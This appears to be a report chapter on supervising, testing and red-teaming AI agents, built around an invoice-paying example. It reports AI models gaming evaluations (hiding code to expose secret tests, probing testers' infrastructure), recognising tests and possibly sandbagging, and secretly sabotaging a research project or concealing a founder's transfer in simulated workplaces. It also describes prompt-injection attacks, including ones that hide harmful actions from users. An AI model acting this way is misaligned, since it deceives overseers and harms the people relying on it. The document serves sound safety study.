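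Human testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The automated reviewer blocked it in 937 (89%), including nearly all of those 143. Testers who met the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, but those who had already answered 50 or more requests blocked it only about 5% of the time. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with the length of the session.

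Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a careless click than a developer whose company's database is at stake. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, not the same people before and after they tired. Testers who click quickly may have been more common among those who reached 50 requests. The 13.6% figure is still not reassuring, but people could do much better when the consequences are their own.

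The 89% should be read alongside the share of ordinary actions the reviewer blocks, since a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a request to clean up proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the reviewer does not examine some file edits.

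In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. But he pointed to the 11% of commands that the automated reviewer let through, and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

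### Where to place human judgement

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action and 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex. On its own, that figure is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The second figure doesn't measure safety, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another design. Together with the experiment, the figures suggest that people engage more with a few meaningful choices than with a stream of small ones.

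Yan tested the idea that people should make their decisions in advance, as general rules, in a study of 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review each one, and a third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

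The group with standing rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with roughly 60% for the people who approved each action and 54% for the automated reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting them up.

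People who approved each action in Yan's study did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, the actions were everyday ones such as sending a message, and more than a third were unwanted, so there was much more to find. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but they do show that no single catch rate describes human review in general.

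Agent makers should also be careful about inferring rules from what people approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that people may repeatedly approve a decision out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so their approval shouldn't be taken as a wish to automate the same decision in future.

For the invoice company, this evidence favours having the manager approve only a few things: changes to suppliers' bank details, the general policy for the month, and any payment above a set amount. Ordinary software can check the other payments against the order and the supplier register. If 15 payments a day needed individual review, the manager could spend ten minutes on each and still have most of the day left.

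### Two studies of people who were paying attention

People also miss mistakes for reasons other than fatigue. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to do with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that caused the supplied checks to fail in another two, and made a silent mistake, which the checks did not catch, in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

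Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent mistakes (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants found and fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the compulsory checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed this mistake, because the total should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not have. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the agent's mistake, but in five of those they looked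 at the evidence and did not recognise what it meant.

Programming skill helped people fix silent mistakes. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the second figure comes from six people. The tasks were also short exercises with planted mistakes, and some mistakes were much easier to find than others.

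*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied supervision on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that try to manipulate visitors, such as pre-ticked consent boxes and misleading claims that a visitor must register. The researchers built 16 sites with one pattern each. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web agent, on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recording of the agent, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

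People supervising an agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the 16 patterns. The two conditions tied at 100% on four patterns, and supervised runs did worse on the other two. For example, the share who avoided a pre-ticked box rose from 33% when working alone to 80% when supervising, but the share who avoided unnecessary registration fell from 40% to 25%. Each percentage is based on only about ten people. Part of the gain came from caution, because participants often abandoned a task when the agent did something unexpected, which the researchers counted as avoiding the manipulation.

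Supervision also narrowed what people looked at, an effect called attentional tunnelling. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons.

When Tang and colleagues ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs did worst on those same five, with avoidance rates between 25% and 82%. The agent referred the right cases, but people often approved them anyway. For example, an invoice agent that asks "This supplier has new bank details, shall I continue?" identifies the risky payment but doesn't give the manager a way to tell whether the details are genuine.

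### A model of reviewer fatigue

If attention runs out, sending more actions to a person can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A language model gives each of 125 coding actions a risk score, and the harness escalates those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r, the probability of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of actions already reviewed, called the load:

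r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, to 80% at 35 reviews and 50% at 50. From 65 reviews onwards, reliability stays at 20%, so the reviewer approves four out of five dangerous actions.

A dangerous action can get through in two ways: the harness never escalates it, or the tired reviewer approves it. Raising the threshold increases the first kind of miss and lowering it increases the second. Turan looked for the share of escalated actions that let the least danger through overall:

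| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything does worse because harmless actions tire the reviewer before dangerous ones arrive. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. If the harness escalates 88% of routine actions, the reviewer sees about 44 requests first and their reliability falls to 0.62, so the attack succeeds nearly 40% of the time. If the harness escalates only 26%, the reviewer sees about 13 first and is still fully alert.

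These results follow from a curve that Turan assumed and did not measure on people. The curve's shape guarantees that too many escalations will eventually do harm, but it does not determine how many are best. Turan's numbers look optimistic compared with Anthropic's experiment, in which even the testers who saw the command early blocked it only about 17% of the time, less than the 20% that Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer. They look less optimistic compared with Yan's participants, who caught about 60%. One person labeled which actions in the simulation were dangerous, and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. A company could use the method, but it would have to measure its own reviewers before choosing a threshold.

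### Changing form, or pushed out

Users are approving individual actions less often, and people disagree about what is replacing approval. One view is that users are moving from approving every action to intervening selectively. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports this with data from Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the period from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for newer users. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

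The technology news site The Decoder read the same figures more sceptically, observing that experienced users grant agents much more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Those interruptions show that users are steering the work, but not that they would notice a dangerous command. Experienced users are also a self-selected group, since people who had a bad experience may have stopped using the product.

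Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents are pushing people out of oversight altogether. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so become less able to take over when it fails. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train models on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and the models learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking. They do not demonstrate this loop in a working product, and much of their evidence on fading skills comes from other kinds of automation or from people's accounts of their own experience.

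Anthropic's own figures partly support this side. On its programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company could reasonably reply that an automated reviewer is better than none, which is the choice many of these users face. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, so programmers' experience may soon be relevant to many other people.

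Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their view. The first is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. But a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. Explanations help only reviewers who still have the attention and skill to question them, and a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, which Mitchell and colleagues regard as an undemonstrated assumption about future systems.

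The two sides could settle part of this by measuring whether people catch harmful actions under the new arrangements, instead of counting how often they click or interrupt. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a remedy that would measure this, in which an organisation plants known errors in the agent's work and records whether the reviewer finds them. The invoice company could insert 20 false changes of bank details a month and use software to cancel each one before any money moves. If the manager caught 18, the approval step would be working. If the manager caught three, the company would have discovered the weakness without losing $40,000, and could shorten the queue, rotate reviewers or require a phone call to the supplier.

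Telling reviewers what they missed may help them catch more mistakes. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent mistakes they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although practice could explain some of the increase. Planting errors also has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use it for other purposes such as performance reviews, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

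## Evaluation: what test results show about an agent in use

Evaluation usually tests the agent itself, whereas planting false bank details tests the manager. If the invoice company runs its agent on 300 old invoices and finds no mistakes, the agent could still make up to about 100 bad payments in every 10,000. Even this limit depends on assumptions that recent tests of AI models have put in doubt.

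### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what an agent can do at its best. Developers use such tests to learn, for example, whether a model could break into a computer network. A behaviour test measures what the agent does under ordinary conditions. The invoice agent may be able to compare a new account number with the supplier register and still skip the comparison one time in 20. A safeguard test checks whether an approval gate, a monitor or an access limit works when the agent does something wrong.

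A good result on one kind of test doesn't imply a good result on another. An agent that behaves well rarely triggers the approval gate, so a month without incidents is little evidence of how well the gate works. To test the gate, the company would have to send both bad and ordinary payments directly to it and count how many of each get through.

### What to test and how to grade it

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as one test with specified inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at that task. The transcript is the record of everything the agent wrote and did during the trial, and the outcome is the state of the world at the end. A transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

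Tests have to cover the whole agent, not just the model. Zhu and Cai cite research on coding agents in which changing the interface affected performance although the model stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.5's score on the CORE-Bench benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic corrected errors in the grading and the tasks and switched to a less restrictive harness. The invoice company therefore can't rely on the model developer's published score. It needs to test the agent with the instructions, tools and permissions it will have in use. A trial with read-only access, for instance, couldn't show that the agent sometimes edits the supplier register.

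Code is the cheapest and most consistent grader. A short program can check that a draft payment has the right amount and account number. But code can reject good answers in an unexpected form. One fault in CORE-Bench was a grader that marked 96.12 as wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…

A language model can grade work that has no single right answer, such as an email asking a supplier about a missing order number. Its verdicts may vary from run to run, so Anthropic recommends comparing them with human experts' verdicts, grading each quality separately and letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. People remain the standard for difficult judgements, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it.

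Anthropic generally prefers to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, since agents often find valid routes that the testers did not foresee. Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer, a view an airline might not share. In Huang's telecom runs, agents reached the right outcome by breaking the company's rules, which is a good reason to grade the transcript as well when a claim is about whether an agent follows rules.

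### What a clean result proves

Let p be the agent's true failure rate, and suppose the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. With 300 clean trials, the exact bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 batches of 300 trials would be clean. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't establish that.

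| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad payments in 10,000 that this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about 1,400 |
| 50 | 5.8% | about 580 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

The company's October claim that at most one payment in 10,000 goes to an unverified account would thus need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough to find faults in a new agent, when the faults are large, but far from enough to support a claim about rare ones.

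Random sampling is also an inefficient way to test for a rare danger. If one invoice in 50 contains new bank details, a random sample of 300 has about six of them, and six trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% on such invoices. The company could instead collect or write 600 invoices with new bank details. If the agent handled all 600 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for these invoices would be 0.5%. Since they make up 200 of every 10,000 invoices, that means at most one bad payment per 10,000, which meets the claim with a fiftieth of the trials that random sampling would need. This works only if the agent never pays an unverified account on any other kind of invoice, so the company should still test some of those.

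The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which testers can easily fail to ensure. Running 30 invoices ten times each doesn't give 300 independent trials, because the agent may fail on a type of invoice that is missing from the 30. Trials can also affect one another. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading files left over from earlier trials. A shortage of computer memory can make many trials fail together. Anthropic recommends starting every trial in a clean environment.

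### Succeeding every time

If an agent completes 95% of its tasks and its failures are independent, it completes eight in a row only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Testers measure occasional success with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and consistent success with pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. A programmer who can discard bad attempts may care mainly about pass@k, but the invoice company needs pass^k because it can't discard a payment that went to the wrong account.

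An average score also does not show how failures are distributed. Two agents could both score 95% if one had a 5% chance of failing on any given invoice and the other always failed on one invoice in 20, perhaps those in a foreign currency, and never on the rest. Running each invoice eight times would tell them apart, since the first agent would get all eight runs right on about 66% of invoices and the second on 95%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the company can send foreign-currency invoices to a person.

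### From the test to real work

To apply a test result to an agent in use, the company has to assume that the test tasks resemble the agent's real work, that the grader is right, that the agent behaves the same in use as in testing, and that the agent does not change afterwards. The 3/n bound accounts only for sampling error. If any of these assumptions is false, a result from 30,000 trials may be as misleading as one from 300.

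It is hard to make tests resemble real use because testers like tasks that are clear, repeatable and easy to grade. Zhu and Cai point out that the software tasks in a well-known measure of AI progress are comparatively clean, and that many agent tests run in environments that testers can reset. The company's old invoices are similarly unrealistic because they don't include the emails that next year's fraudsters will write, and an employee has already sorted out the confusing invoices.

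Anthropic suggests turning failures that users report into new tasks, and testing both cases where the agent should act and cases where it should not. When its staff tested web search in Claude, they included questions that required a search and questions that the model could answer without one, because testing only the first kind could have produced a model that searched for almost everything. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices could also let it draft payments for a month while employees continue to prepare the real ones. Comparing the two would test the agent on current invoices without risking any money.

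### Wrong grades and cheating

Graders sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic describes tasks in which METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, asked agents to reach a stated score but set the grader to require a higher one. Models that followed the instruction therefore failed and did worse than models that ignored it. Testers can catch such faults by writing a reference solution, checking that it passes, and reading transcripts. If a strong model fails all 100 trials of a task, the task is probably broken.

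An agent can also get a good grade by cheating. METR (2026) found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited as cheating. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

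| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Discarding the attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had also given METR updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report.

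The model's open misbehavior somewhat reassured METR, because a company that notices this much cheating would probably notice something worse. METR might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. A low cheating rate could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR thinks assessors can't determine which from a traditional test before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

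The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks in which they must find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model in its analysis attempted to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train their models.

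In one case, AISI mistakenly set a task that had no solution. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that other agents in a July 2026 test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Asking models whether they cheated works badly, because they did not consistently admit it and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI uses a second language model to monitor transcripts, and estimated how much cheating this monitor misses by running it on cases that people had already identified. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes.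 It knows of no successful cheating in those results, but its reviewers can report only the cheating they recognise.

The invoice company can take simpler precautions. It should store the right answers where the agent can't reach them, read a sample of the successful transcripts as well as the failures, and decide in advance how to score a suspicious success.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could undermine a test even when the tasks and grading are sound. In a behaviour test, the model may act more carefully than in real use, or it may act worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a capability test, it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

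In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They had 12 models read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They summarised the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models the newest did best.

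Li and colleagues summarise an earlier measurement by Needham and colleagues (2025), which found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues showed that the choice of questions can change a model's result considerably. They also found that how genuine a transcript of real use looked depended on which model had produced it, an effect that accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. Their figures also measure what models can recognise when asked, and a model at work may not consider the question at all.

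Other researchers count how often models mention being tested without being prompted to. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, and in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Li and colleagues. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported significantly more such mentions from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. Each rate comes from a different test, so they don't form a trend.

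Counts of how often models mention being tested are also lower bounds on how often they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few explicit mentions in its own tests but warned that models may recognise a test without writing so. Researchers can look for this in a model's internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned a test in about 1% of conversation turns, and in another 6.5% only its internal activity suggested that it had recognised one. Anthropic also described the test awareness of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, as significant and not always put into words.

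Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* recounts that Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some tests when Anthropic altered its internal activity to suppress this awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar experiments in which the effect differed between models in size and even direction. It also cites a 2026 study of open-weight models in which adding or removing written remarks about a test had at most a small effect on the answers. There is good evidence that models can recognise tests, but testers have no general way to correct their results for this.

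*The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that limits the claim made from a test score to the conditions in which the testers obtained it. The paper also describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, and used the skill BrowseComp measures to get around the test. Some tests may therefore become less informative as models improve.

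### Automated audits with Petri

Writing realistic situations by hand takes a long time, so developers increasingly use models to do it. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this, in October 2025. A person writes a short seed instruction, for example to test whether the target model would help an employee hide a mistake. An auditor model then invents the details and simulates the user and the software tools over many turns, adapting to what the target does. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, cooperation with misuse and other traits. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seed instructions on every target, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target.

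Details that the auditor invents can reveal to the target that it is being tested. Petri 2.0 therefore added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting, and Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by hand. On Claude models, the two measures together lowered evaluation awareness by a median of 47%, counting only awareness that the models put into words. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave appear later and among more routine material, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misbehaviour may therefore simply mean that the target did not notice the opportunity.

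*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a different measure of realism: how often a judge model, shown one Petri transcript and one from real use, picks the Petri transcript as the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick Petri's half the time. On coding tasks it did so 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% once the auditor could draw on real instructions, tool descriptions and code. The model being tested, Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less in the more realistic tests.

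Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. With a rewritten scenario and real materials, the test fooled the judge only 19.3% of the time, apparently because the situation looked like a test. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to rate real conversations as less realistic when they involved harmful requests. A test involving a routine invoice is therefore easier to pass off as real use than one involving an emergency, although the company has most reason to test emergencies.

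Petri 3.0, which Anthropic announced in May 2026, has an add-on called Dish that runs tests with the agent's real instructions and harness, which brings the audit closer to testing the whole agent. Anthropic also transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral.

One run of a test scenario can give a very misleading picture of an agent. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to look for serious failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a startup founder close down his company. The model sent 11 investors a notice with a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, wrote a reply that left out a $35,000 transfer to the founder, and removed the transfer from a spreadsheet at his request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another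 run, it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice but later warned investors not to rely on the notice, even though the founder had by then told it to stop acting.

In a second scenario, the agent had objected to an AI research project. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the project in 11 of 20 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Ten of the other 11 models never did so, but with only 20 runs each, their true rates could plausibly be as high as 14%. In 12 of its runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to show that awareness mattered. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures because they had refined the scenario on a few models, including Gemini, until it produced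 interesting failures. The figures also don't estimate how often such failures happen at real companies.

### Changes after the test

Anthropic recommends catching drift by moving tasks the agent has mastered into a regression suite, a set of tests it should pass almost every time, and running the suite continuously. The invoice company could test the agent every night on 300 invoices of a kind it has mastered. This would probably reveal a sudden fault that affected 5% of payments, but not a rise in bad payments from one in 10,000 to five in 10,000. It would also miss changes in the invoices, such as a new kind of fraud, so the company needs to monitor live payments and add new tasks. It also needs to retest the agent after any change to it.

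### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. Suppose the invoice company uses one agent to summarise suppliers' emails and another to draft payments. A fraudster writes that the company has already confirmed a new account number by phone. The first agent accurately reports "new account, confirmed by phone". In the second agent's tests, that phrase always meant that an employee had made the call, so it drafts the payment and the money goes to the fraudster. Both agents did what they had done correctly in hundreds of separate tests.

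In such a case, testing has to cover the whole chain, and the 3/n rule then applies to complete runs. Three hundred clean trials of each agent separately don't amount to 300 clean trials of the two working together. Longer exchanges can bring out further problems. Zhu and Cai cite research in which groups of models debating a question drifted away from it over time. They also warn of correlated failure, which could arise here if both agents used the same model and accepted the same false statement.

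Reid and colleagues count multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in current methods, and explain why it gets harder once agents deal with other organisations. A company that controls every agent can test the whole system. If a supplier's agent negotiates payment dates with the invoice agent, the company can't inspect the supplier's agent or stop its owner from changing it the next day. On the open internet, the company may not know whose agent it is dealing with. Petri 2.0 includes scenarios about collusion between agents, but each run has a single target, so it can show whether one agent would go along with a scheme in a simulation, but not what a group of real agents would do together.

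## Red-teaming: searching for failures with an adversary

A red team tries to make the agent or its safeguards fail. For the invoice company, this means writing new kinds of fraudulent emails before fraudsters do. The team's members may be employees, hired specialists, members of the public competing for prizes, or other AI models.

### The worst case instead of the average

Let p(x) be the probability that the invoice agent pays the wrong account after reading an email x. An evaluation estimates the average of p(x) over the emails the company normally receives. A red team looks for the largest p(x) among all the emails an attacker could send. The average might be 0.01% even though the red team has found an email that works 60% of the time. The worst case is then at least 60%. Another team might raise that lower limit by finding an email that works 90% of the time, but failed attempts never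 establish an upper limit.

The 3/n bound is therefore little help against attackers. In a public challenge described by Willison (2026), about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from a developer's AI assistant by emailing it, and all of them failed. The formula would put the success rate below 0.05% per attempt, but only for attempts by similar people with similar ideas, so it doesn't cover a fraudster with a better idea. Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advised against using such an agent where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

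Testers also need to repeat a successful attack, because a model's output varies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks from a public competition on the same models, and many did not work reliably. To learn how useful an attack would be to a thief, the invoice company would have to send the same email 20 or 30 times.

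### What there is to attack

Most agents combine their developer's instructions and the material they read into a single input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), identifies this lack of separation as the weakness behind prompt injection. Any text that an outsider can influence is therefore worth testing, including emails, attachments and suppliers' websites in the case of the invoice agent.

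A red team can also target the agent's tools and their suppliers. If the company buys a currency-conversion service, the team could replace it with a dishonest copy in a test environment and see whether the wrong amounts are caught. The agent's memory needs a longer test, because a false statement stored in March may not affect a payment until June. Other agents can also pass on false information, such as the supposed phone confirmation of a new account. Companies have few established methods to follow for these tests. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists adversarial testing of several agents working together as a research priority, and describes risk management for such systems and for agents' supply chains as an area still being researched.

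Finally, an attacker can target the person who approves or checks the agent's work, by exploiting approval fatigue or by controlling what that person sees. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed tested whether attackers could control what the user sees. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. In one successful attack, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the agent marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary.

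This requirement makes the published success rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also met the other criteria in about half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, had a published rate of 0.5%, but the researchers put the rate of harmful action for the more robust models at 1% to 3%. The published rate is more relevant to a company that reads only its agent's replies, because a company that reads the agent's action record might catch the attacks that failed only at concealment.

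### Two public competitions

The first large red-teaming competition for AI agents took place in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every kind of scenario. Attacks placed in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks in direct conversation.

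The 2026 successor had 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, compared with 27.1% for similar attacks a year earlier. We can't tell from this drop how much agents improved, because the second competition used different scenarios, usually required concealment and gave the attacker only one message.

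In another respect, the 2026 rules made attacks easier, because participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, but this holds only against attackers no better than the participants.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that models differed sharply in how easily they were hijacked, with no consistent link to capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. A company choosing a model therefore can't assume that the most capable one is also the hardest to hijack.

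### Attempts or scenarios

A success rate depends heavily on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. Participants in the 2026 competition succeeded in only 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but they broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results at least once. Anthropic found a similar gap in July 2026 when it tested Claude Opus 5 with an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario, and it succeeded in 0.56% of all attempts but broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once.

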